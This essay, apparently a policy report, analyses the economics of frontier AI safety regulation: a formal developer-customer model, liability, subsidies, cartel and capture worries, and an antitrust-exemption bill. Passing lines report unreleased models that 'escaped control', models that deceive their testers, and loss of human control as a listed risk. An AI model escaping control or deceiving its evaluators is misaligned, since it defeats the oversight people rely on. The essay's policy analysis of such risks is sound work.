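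*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a formal model to show how the same motive could work in AI. In the model, one developer sells access to its AI system to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies lose reputation or face fines when such accidents happen, but in the basic version of the model the developer bears none of these losses.

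The game has four steps. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot, and finally the agencies compete for travellers.

An agency's cost per unit sold is a + b/S^β, where S is the total safety training behind its chatbot, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents when S = 1, and β measures how quickly training reduces that extra cost. The agency adds training until another unit of training would cost more than it saves. Its target is S = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of a unit of training and A measures how strongly the agency's profit responds to its costs. If β = 1, bA = 100 and λ = 1, the target is 10. If the developer's training is worth 4 units to the agency, the agency adds the other 6.

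The developer gains from safer models because agencies will pay more for them, but it keeps only part of the gain. Suppose $1 million of extra training would be worth $300,000 to each of five agencies, or $1.5 million in total, and the developer can capture half of that in fees. It would collect $750,000 and lose $250,000, so it would not invest, although the industry as a whole would be $500,000 better off. The agencies would share the bill if they could act together, but they bargain separately, after the developer has spent the money, and none has a reason to pay for the others' benefit. With ten agencies instead of five, the developer would collect $1.5 million and make the investment.

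Competition pushes up the agencies' own spending on safety, because an agency whose chatbot has fewer accidents can take business from the others. Under Tsoy's formulas, five agencies with moderately similar services (similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with β at 1) each aim for about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. That is still about 3% below the level that would be best for the agencies, the developer and travellers as buyers combined. But more competition does not always mean more safety. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five cuts each one's target by about 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from avoiding accidents.

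The model also partly supports critics of mandates. If a law forced the developer to raise its contribution from 4 units to 6, each agency would cut its own from 6 to 4. The chatbots would be no safer, although the industry might save money by training one model instead of five. A rule makes the chatbots safer only if it requires more than the market already supplies.

| Policy in Tsoy's model | Effect on safety training | Effect on profits |
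|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the agencies' chatbots | Rises if the standard exceeds the level they already reach | Can rise or fall; agencies may stop using the model if the standard is too strict |
| Minimum standard for the developer's model | Total rises only if the developer's contribution alone exceeds the agencies' target | A moderate standard can raise the industry's total; a strict one can drive the developer out |
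| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Fall |
| Subsidy for safety training | Rises if it goes to whoever's spending sets the total | Rise, at public expense |

With β at 1, a subsidy covering a fifth of the agencies' training costs would raise their target by about 12%. If the developer already did all the training, the subsidy would have to go to the developer instead. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the companies could pay for part of the subsidy.

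A moderate standard for the developer can therefore benefit the industry and still fail the gain test. In the example with five agencies, a law requiring the $1 million of training would leave the agencies $750,000 better off and the developer $250,000 worse off. A subsidy of just over $250,000, paid for by the agencies, would leave everyone better off.

The model leaves out most of the dispute over frontier AI. It covers small, frequent errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare omits harm to consumers from accidents, though an appendix adds it, and the model leaves out people outside the market. It also assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful, so it cannot account for a biologist's complaint about refusals. It has only one developer, with no launch date to meet, so it cannot show whether competition would lead developers to shorten their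 tests. According to an appendix, several developers would charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety, though this extension does not include a race to release first.

### What regulators can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that useful knowledge is scattered among people who deal with particular circumstances, and that no central authority can collect it all. Opponents of AI rules make a similar argument about AI laboratories. An engineer may know that a safeguard fails in very long conversations, while the official drafting the standard has never heard of the problem.

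Arbel, a law professor who wants more safety work, accepts much of this. He writes that laboratories hold a great deal of local knowledge that regulators in Washington lack. He also cites studies in which scores on safety tests correlated strongly with general capability, so a regulator that demanded a high score might simply reward the more powerful model. He concludes that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt.

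The California and New York laws illustrate how hard it is to write a good rule. By Epoch AI's count, no model from Anthropic or Google reached the computing threshold for the laws' main duties.

Officials' limited technical knowledge is a good reason to avoid detailed technical mandates, but a weaker reason to oppose every kind of rule. A duty to report incidents does not require officials to know in advance what will go wrong, and it gives them some of the knowledge they lack. In California, developers write their own safety frameworks, which can draw on their engineers' knowledge. Developers do not always have the answer either. If nobody yet knows how to detect a model that deceives its testers, leaving the decision to the developer does not solve the problem.

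A mistaken rule also delays the benefits of a good model. Suppose a new model would be worth $12 billion a year more to its users than the old one. A month's review would then cost them about $1 billion, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces expected harm by more than that. A review of a travel chatbot almost certainly would not, but a review of a model that could break into power grids might.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that anyone can make such estimates for a technology this transformative. In *Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* (2023), he compared AI to the printing press, whose effects nobody foresaw, and treated catastrophe as one distant possibility among many. His scepticism gives reason to doubt anyone who claims to know the chance of disaster, and equally to doubt the claim that customers and courts will notice each danger in time.

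### Liability and insurance

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that existing law forbids most of the bad things people might do with AI, such as hacking, stealing money or making a biological weapon. Police can use AI to prevent these crimes, and prosecutors can charge anyone who commits them. But criminal law mainly targets the attacker, so it gives developers little reason to make their models less useful to attackers. It also does not deter someone who expects to escape or die.

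Civil liability can influence the developer directly. In the earlier example of the biologists' assistant, removing the refusals was worth $10,000 a year to the software firm but added $50,000 a year in expected harm to strangers. If courts made the developer pay for all of that harm, it would charge at least $50,000 a year to remove the refusals, and the firm would keep them because removing them was worth less than that. No regulator would have to decide which questions a biologist may ask. The main advantage of liability over detailed rules is that it gives the developer a reason to use everything it knows about its model.

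This works only if the developer can pay. Suppose the $50,000 comes from a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster. A developer with $5 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5,000 a year, and it would gain by removing the refusals. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A developer with $20 billion would expect to lose $20,000 a year and would keep the refusals. Zuckerberg's argument about liability is therefore more convincing for a company as rich as Meta than for a start-up with a similar model.

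Victims must also trace the harm to the developer. An attacker might use two models, a search engine and his own training in biology. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer would have no records of its use. If victims could prove their case only one time in ten, even a developer with unlimited money would expect to pay $5,000 instead of $50,000. Courts could in principle multiply damages by ten to make up for the cases victims can't prove, but then damages for the disaster would be $500 billion, which hardly any company could pay. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to award damages.

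In an extension of his model, Tsoy finds that changing how liability is split between a developer and its customers, without changing the total, does not affect safety, because the developer passes its share on through higher fees. New liability increases safety if training can prevent the accidents it covers. Otherwise, the extra cost can reduce safety spending by making the whole business less profitable.

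Insurance can solve part of the judgment-proof problem, since a policy can pay out more than the developer owns. An insurer can also do some of a regulator's work by inspecting the developer, requiring precautions and charging careless companies more. It has a stronger incentive than a regulator to assess the risk correctly because its own money is at stake. But if the premium does not depend on the developer's conduct, insurance weakens the developer's incentive to be careful.

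Insurers do best with many similar accidents that happen independently. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% yearly chance of an AI failure that costs $1 million, and the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million in a typical year. If every hospital uses the same model and a single flaw makes it fail everywhere at once, the average yearly loss is still $10 million, but the insurer pays $1 billion about once a century and nothing in other years. It needs far more capital to cover that risk and has no record of past disasters from which to calculate a price. It would probably exclude the worst cases or cap its payments, and the public would bear the remaining losses.

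Requiring every frontier developer to carry insurance would be a new binding rule, and officials would still have to decide how much cover was enough.

The legal economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their risks, and it costs less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI has features that favour each approach. Courts are probably enough to deal with a chatbot's bad legal advice, but after a biological attack that killed thousands of strangers, a developer might be unable to pay or might escape a lawsuit, which favours precautions before release.

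### Tax credits and government purchasing

Governments can also pay for safety instead of requiring it. Arbel calls this "catalytic regulation" and argues that it suits a political climate hostile to mandates. His first proposal is a tax credit for safety research, based on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies had plenty of money but little reason to spend it on small groups of patients. Hundreds of such drugs won approval in the following decades. Frontier developers also have plenty of money, so the credit is meant to influence where they assign their next engineers.

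Tax officials would have to tell safety research from ordinary product development, and work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could be either. Arbel proposes audits, and argues that developers already spend so much on capabilities that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy there would make no sense. But diverting it may be easier than he thinks, because a company could relabel work it had already planned. The public would then pay for research that would have happened anyway.

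A second credit would go to business customers, who might get back 10% of what they spent on a certified model. Foreign developers could qualify too, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to meet American energy standards when buyers got a tax advantage. The credit could give customers a reason to consider strangers' safety. In the biologists' case, a credit worth more than $10,000 a year would persuade the firm to accept the refusals, and society would still gain if the credit cost less than the $50,000 of harm it prevented. But a discount on certified models would not tempt a criminal who wants an uncertified one. The government would also need a safety test good enough to justify the certificate, so the credit would still face the knowledge problem.

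Prizes are cheaper, and Arbel suggests a presidential medal for safety research, modelled on the Baldrige award for quality in American business. An analysis commissioned by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs that award, estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a federal workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Workplaces that were already safe may be more likely to join, so the programme may explain only part of the difference.

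Government purchasing gives officials more leverage over developers. Under Arbel's proposed "AI Safety Charter", developers that showed leadership in safety would get priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. A public buyer can ask for protections that benefit people outside the sale, which an ordinary customer has little reason to do. It can also change its conditions with the next contract instead of waiting for a new law. But it can just as easily demand a model with fewer safeguards. A developer that earns most of its money from private customers could also turn down the contract and keep its model as it is.

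## The case that rules shaped by developers serve developers first

Two groups of critics share the premise that whoever writes the rules for AI decides whom those rules benefit. Challengers and some competition lawyers fear that the leading companies will write rules that keep everyone else out. Consumer and safety organisations think that developers' interests conflict with the public's, and that the government therefore has to impose its own rules instead of adopting rules that developers write. Most of these critics want binding rules for AI, unlike Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

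### The cartel charge

In September 2026, on the weekend when Amodei called for coordinated pacing, Aidan Gomez published the essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* Gomez heads Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. He agrees that AI needs guardrails and warns that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. But he objects to what he calls "a cartel by any other name", in which a handful of Silicon Valley companies would define the safety standards, decide how fast the technology progresses and get an exemption from competition law to do it.

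Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also says the AI giants want a "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the investor and computer scientist Andy Konwinski warned that private companies were starting to decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may do. The Trump administration called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

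A cartel is an agreement among competitors to limit what they sell, raise prices or divide up customers. If the leading developers agreed to release better models more slowly, their customers would lose, because someone paying $20 a month would keep paying the same price for an older model. But Cohere might gain, because companies outside a cartel usually do well when its members hold back, and Cohere would have extra months to catch up. Cohere would have more to fear if the leaders also wrote the standards it had to meet, or chose the evaluators who decided whether it had met them. Gomez's two historical precedents involve that kind of control.

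### Credit ratings and car dealers

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, so it gave official status to three rating firms. According to Gomez, the SEC never published criteria for joining them, and there were still only three firms 25 years later. Gomez adds that the firms, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated, then gave top ratings to the mortgage securities that nearly brought down the world economy.

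The count of three is correct, but the SEC admitted four more firms between 1975 and the early 1990s, and mergers brought the number back down. Congress created an open registration process in 2006, and by 2008 there were ten recognised firms. The original three still issue more than nine-tenths of all ratings.

The rating-firm precedent fits AI evaluators better than AI developers, because official status protected the rating firms from competition but gave the companies they rated no such protection. In a similar arrangement for AI, developers would choose an evaluator from a short official list and pay for the evaluation. Anthropic's framework allows for something close to this, although it also suggests ways to make evaluators more independent.

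Opening the list to more evaluators might not be enough. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, the smallest of the three firms, won business, its two larger rivals issued more generous and less informative ratings. Issuers that can choose among raters can favour lenient ones, and a developer with ten evaluators to choose from could do the same. Who chooses and pays the evaluator may therefore matter more than how many firms qualify.

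Gomez's other precedent is the European Motor Vehicle Block Exemption of 1985. Carmakers lobbied for relief from competition law, arguing that they had to control who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex and safety-critical. European regulators did not substantially open up the trade until 2002.

That exemption covered agreements between a manufacturer and its own dealers. Ford and Volkswagen could not use it to agree on when to launch new cars, which is closer to what the AI companies want. Competition law is usually stricter on agreements between rivals, so in this respect the AI companies are asking for more. AI developers could make much the same safety argument as the carmakers for letting only approved partners test, modify or build on their models, and the restriction might protect the public, the developers' profits or both. The European case also shows that an exemption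 can last a long time once an industry has organised itself around it.

### Capture theory

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules or regulators that govern it to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

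Stigler treated regulation as something companies get from politicians in exchange for votes and money. The state can offer an industry subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and fixed prices. In AI, a licence that only rich companies can obtain would be a barrier to new competitors, and a ban on open-weight models would remove a substitute for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

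Companies often win because they care more about each rule than anyone else. A rule that brought one developer $300 million a year and cost 100 million users $5 each would leave society $200 million worse off. The developer could sensibly spend tens of millions to get it. Hardly any user would write to a senator over $5, and most would never find out that the rule had cost them anything.

Stigler's evidence included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. He also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher in states where many farmers used trucks and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they carried freight over longer distances.

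Capture theory predicts less well when the public is paying attention. In 1978, Congress ended federal control of airline routes and fares, although most large airlines opposed the change. It also passed costly pollution laws that decade. The risk of capture therefore depends on how officials make a rule and who is paying attention.

AI rules carry some extra risk of favoring developers because officials depend on developers for technical knowledge. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that the vast majority of AI safety efforts have been voluntary and led by companies. Its examples include testing standards that companies such as Scale AI set or helped set at the British and American AI safety institutes.

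### Whether safety cooperation needs an antitrust exemption

American antitrust law bans some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, whatever the reasons for them. Courts judge other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Safety is an awkward defence under both approaches. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by telling the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. Developers who said that competition was making them skip safety tests would be arguing much the same thing.

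Nicholas Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that developers should have some leeway to cooperate. He wrote that fear of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation even when it is legal, and that Congress could borrow from existing laws on joint research and information sharing. The kinds of cooperation he lists carry quite different risks for customers and competitors.

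| Cooperation | Safety benefit, according to Felstead | Possible harm to customers or other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Finds dangers that one company would miss | Rivals learn about unreleased products |
| Sharing reports of incidents | Prevents repeated mistakes | Excluded developers go on making them |
| Pooling computing power for safety work | Allows faster tests and supports smaller laboratories | Members use the results to improve their products |
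| Writing common standards | Raises the minimum and makes models comparable | Standards suit the members' systems and shut out others |
| Agreeing to pause development | Gives time to investigate a danger | Customers wait longer for better products |

AI developers already cooperate in some ways. Felstead cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. An agreement to pause development would be harder. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead wrote that antitrust law might prevent one.

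Supporters of an exemption say that existing law blocks more modest work too. Their main example is work to counter distillation by Chinese laboratories. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had not even discussed how to do this because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Its authors had an interest in the outcome, since their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, gave input on the bill they were defending. They cite cybersecurity as a precedent. Federal agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year.

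Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in July. It would let companies share information and help each other with six kinds of serious AI risk, including theft by hostile countries, help with weapons, loss of human control and autonomous self-improvement. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. The software industry's trade association endorsed the bill, according to Banks's office (2026). By September, senators had also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

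The drafters did include safeguards. Companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, and to prove this if sued. Before agreeing to a delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk worried them and what they planned to restrict. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay would probably make AI more dangerous overall.

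But several gaps in the bill would worry a challenger or a customer. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but not wait for its approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. The department would have to keep the notices secret from the public, so customers might never learn of an agreement they could challenge. Courts would also have no clear way to weigh a delay's harms against its benefits. If four companies sincerely agreed to a year's delay that reduced a listed risk very slightly, the exemption would protect them however much the delay harmed their customers.

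The explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts is also narrower than it looks. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists these as things that stay illegal, but the ban in the bill refers only to the clause on sharing information. Price-fixing could hardly pass the exclusive-purpose test, but a boycott might, if several developers agreed to refuse a customer they suspected of distilling their models. That could be a sensible precaution or a way to ruin a competitor, and the companies would decide which customers to suspect.

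Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, in the Washington Monthly's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they propose a structure for safety talks between developers until Washington provides real leadership. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal antitrust agency, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company might want both because it wants permission to coordinate until a law arrives, but once it had that permission, it might press less hard for the law.

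In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, suggests using such a review to check that the security reasons are genuine and that a coalition's practices do not become barriers to other companies. Reviews often take months, but the department sped them up during the COVID-19 pandemic. Still, its approval would not stop customers from suing.

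On 18 September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. The companies could reply that talking about safety is not the same as agreeing to sell worse products. But the case helps explain why a cautious company lawyer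 might forbid even useful talks.

In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), the venture capital firm a16z proposed a compromise that would give clear legal protection to cooperation on AI testing, open standards and similar work, but not to companies with market power in highly concentrated industries. This would prevent most of the abuses that Gomez fears. It would also exclude the companies whose cooperation matters most for catastrophic risk, if they have market power. A narrower exemption could cover leading companies for testing and incident reports, and require prior approval for any delay.

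### The demand that government write the rules

Consumer and safety groups want Congress to settle the question by taking the decision away from the companies. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate with three demands, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published. They want:

- mandatory safety standards that the government sets and enforces;
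- mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models, including before a developer uses them internally;
- a federal minimum that leaves states free to add stricter rules.

The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They acknowledge that the companies' voluntary transparency promises are progress, but say the companies still decide how transparent to be. They also accuse developers of hiding part of what happened when unreleased models escaped control.

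Anthropic already supports outside evaluation and a federal minimum that states can exceed in most areas. OpenAI's plan for a single national framework conflicts with the letter's demand to protect state laws, and Google's proposed industry-funded regulator conflicts with its demand that government set the standards. The letter does not specify what those standards should contain. Officials would still need technical knowledge, and most of it is inside the companies.

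Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argues that rules must ensure that AI laboratories make decisions in the public interest. Wheeler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. Other Brookings proposals would give industry a role under public supervision. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends a supervised process for writing standards, a market that rewards companies for exceeding them, and continuous compliance checks. One of its models is the body that sets reliability standards for North America's power grid. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) applies a similar idea to a proposal that AI executives made to the heads of the G7 governments. It advises the governments to accept if officials and civil society join the process and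 the results are enforceable.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they would fund and which would coordinate testing before release and incident reporting. Its model is FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, but no government agency supervises the new body, and Austin points out that FINRA works only because the SEC supervises it.

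Austin's broader complaint is that a few executives and officials are deciding how to govern AI in private meetings. The White House Accord lets the companies meet regularly to set safety standards, which Austin thinks looks like "a soft antitrust waiver". But the FTC had opened an investigation of the industry weeks earlier, and Trump had threatened companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. So the administration can permit the cooperation it likes and threaten to punish the rest. This danger differs from industry capture because officials have power over the companies and no statute governs how they use it.

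Austin begins with a remark Altman made while explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. He said society should tolerate "some bad things happening" in exchange for what AI offers and for people's freedom to act. Every society that allows cars makes a similar trade by accepting some road deaths, and Anthropic also accepts some risk whenever it releases a model. Biologists whose legitimate questions an AI model refuses to answer might well agree with Altman. Austin's stronger point is that nobody elected him to make this choice for the people who bear the risk. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The poll is good evidence that people want someone other than the companies to set standards, but it does not show how much delay they would accept.

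Most of these plans rely on outside evaluators to protect the public, but Karpf doubts that they would stay independent under Amodei's. He asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator working beside its staff for a fifth of that would have a strong reason to apply for one. Bank supervisors can work inside banks, he argues, because the government requires the banks to admit them. He thinks Anthropic's evaluators would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

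Some recent evidence supports this view. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing trade secrets, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, and publishing the details of a weakness can help attackers. But a developer that can delete an embarrassing finding by citing either concern has much less to fear from an evaluator. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators voluntarily is worth less if the company keeps that power.

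### Replies to the critics

Most of the proposals, like the California and New York laws, exempt small companies, and defenders point out that this keeps mandatory audits from bankrupting start-ups. But the exemption helps a challenger only while it stays small. A company with $490 million in revenue, just under the $500 million threshold in those states, might have to pay for its first audits just as it becomes a serious rival to the leaders, who would by then have years of practice. Thresholds also offer little protection if every large customer comes to expect the leaders' standards.

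Leading developers have also backed rules that would cost them money, such as Anthropic's proposed fines based on worldwide revenue. This is some evidence of sincerity, but a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more, which economists call raising rivals' costs. For example, a leader would gain from a requirement that cost it $50 million if the requirement drove out a challenger and brought the leader $200 million in new profit. A leader's support for a rule is more convincing when the rule applies only to leaders, because such a rule cannot directly hurt smaller rivals.

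In 2023, when critics said that early AI rules would benefit only the biggest companies, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* replied that not every safety rule was regulatory capture and that even challengers were asking the government to act. A selfish motive does not make a proposal wrong. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. The bootleggers' gain is a reason to read such a law carefully, but it does not show whether Sunday drinking is harmful. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere would benefit if its larger rivals had less influence.

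Mueller and Yoo (2026) also reject the idea that private authorship is the problem. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, they argue that voluntary standards from open processes with many participants are the best workable choice because ideal regulation is unattainable. Their proposal answers Gomez better than it answers the Senate letter. An open process would let Cohere take part, but a developer could still ignore a voluntary standard that protected the public against the developer's own interests.

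### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies have spent heavily on these disputes, much of it to prevent rules. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes state AI laws and wants a single national framework, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Counting only these early sums, the opponents of state laws are ahead by more than nine to one.

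Spending on federal lobbying is smaller. In 2024 OpenAI reported $1.76 million, Anthropic $720,000 and Cohere $230,000. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, reported more than $24 million. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were each spending about $3 million a year and Meta about $26 million.

These figures fit only part of the cartel argument. If the leading companies mainly wanted strict rules to keep out challengers, more of their money should have gone to candidates who supported such rules. Brockman's donations supported the opposing side, even though his company now asks for mandatory rules. But Stigler's theory can also explain a campaign for weak federal rules that override stronger state ones, because developers would gain a lot while each member of the public would lose only a little.

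Civil society also has some ties to the companies. Brad Carson, a former congressman, co-founded both ARI, which published the letter to the Senate, and the campaign network that received Anthropic's $20 million. Alex Bores, who signed the letter as an individual, sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made his run for Congress its first target. These links do not discredit the letter's demands, but readers should know about them, as they should about Gomez running a rival company.

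### Rules that are harder to capture

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a test of the idea on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because the experiment combined several changes, it doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. Pollution measurements are also easier to recheck than findings about whether a model deceives its testers.

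The US Senate voted in 2010 to have an independent board assign raters to certain new securities, which would have addressed the conflict of interest in Gomez's example. The final law instead required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Legislators could just as easily drop Anthropic's optional version of the idea for AI evaluators.

Public funding would address Karpf's question about salaries. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million a year, enough to pay 50 evaluators $400,000 each. The government would have to collect the levy and hire the evaluators, so that the developer could not threaten to stop paying. Evaluators could still hope for a job at the company later. A waiting period before they could accept one would reduce that temptation but make recruitment harder, because many people qualified to evaluate frontier models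 want to work on them.

Published criteria would let any competent evaluator qualify and help a challenger see why an official had rejected it. The criteria should also guarantee evaluators the right to publish their conclusions. A developer could ask a public official to remove a trade secret or a dangerous technical detail, but could not remove it themselves.

The Senate bill would benefit from similar protections. Congress could make each agreed delay expire after 90 days unless the Justice Department approved an extension, and require the department to publish the notice once the danger had passed. Customers and challengers could then compare the companies' stated reasons for the delay with what the companies did during it.

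## What models and experiments say about a shared safety floor

A game with two companies shows how a safety floor, or shared minimum standard, could help the companies it binds. Each company is about to launch a model and can either be careful and spend two more months on tests, or go fast and skip them. The table gives a company's profit in arbitrary units.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
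|---|---|---|
| Profit if careful | 6 | 1 |
| Profit if fast | 8 | 3 |

A company earns 2 more by going fast, whatever its rival does. It earns 8 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 3 instead of 1 against a fast one. Both companies therefore go fast and earn 3 each, although each would earn 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to be careful doesn't change the outcome, because each company would still gain 2 by breaking it.

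A fine changes the outcome if a fast company expects to pay more than 2. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed 8. Both companies are then careful, and each earns 6 and pays no fines, so the rule passes both the gain test and the compliance test. A fine of 7 would leave both worse off than no rule. The expected fine would be only 1.75, so both would still go fast, and each would earn 1.25 on average instead of 3.

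The companies might both stay careful without a law if they play the game repeatedly. Suppose each launches a model every few months, sees whether the other skipped its tests, and permanently stops being careful once the other has. Going fast then earns a company an extra 2 now but loses it 3 in every later round. Staying careful is better if a company values next round's profit at least 40% as much as this round's. The arrangement fails if a company can hide skipped tests, or if one early launch could win the market permanently.

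Now suppose one of the two companies lags behind the other, and its best chance of winning customers is to launch first. If both are careful, most buyers stay with the leader, and the laggard earns 2 instead of 6. The other payoffs stay the same, so without a rule both still go fast and earn 3 each. The floor therefore raises the leader's earnings from 3 to 6 and lowers the laggard's from 3 to 2.

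The laggard is also harder to deter. It gains 6 by going fast against a careful leader, so with the same one-in-four chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 24. The two companies still earn more in total with the floor (8 instead of 6), and a transfer of 2 from the leader would leave each with 4. Antitrust law would make it hard for rivals to pay each other to hold back, but a government could tax the leader and pay for the laggard's tests.

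Exempting the laggard is simpler, and most AI laws exempt small companies. But in this game, the leader would then be careful and the laggard fast, so the leader would earn 1 and the laggard 8. An exemption works only if the exempt company is too small to take many of the leader's customers.

### The basic race

Most later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In this model, n developers compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, defined as ability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

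A developer earns 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The term e, called enmity, measures how much the developer minds losing. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

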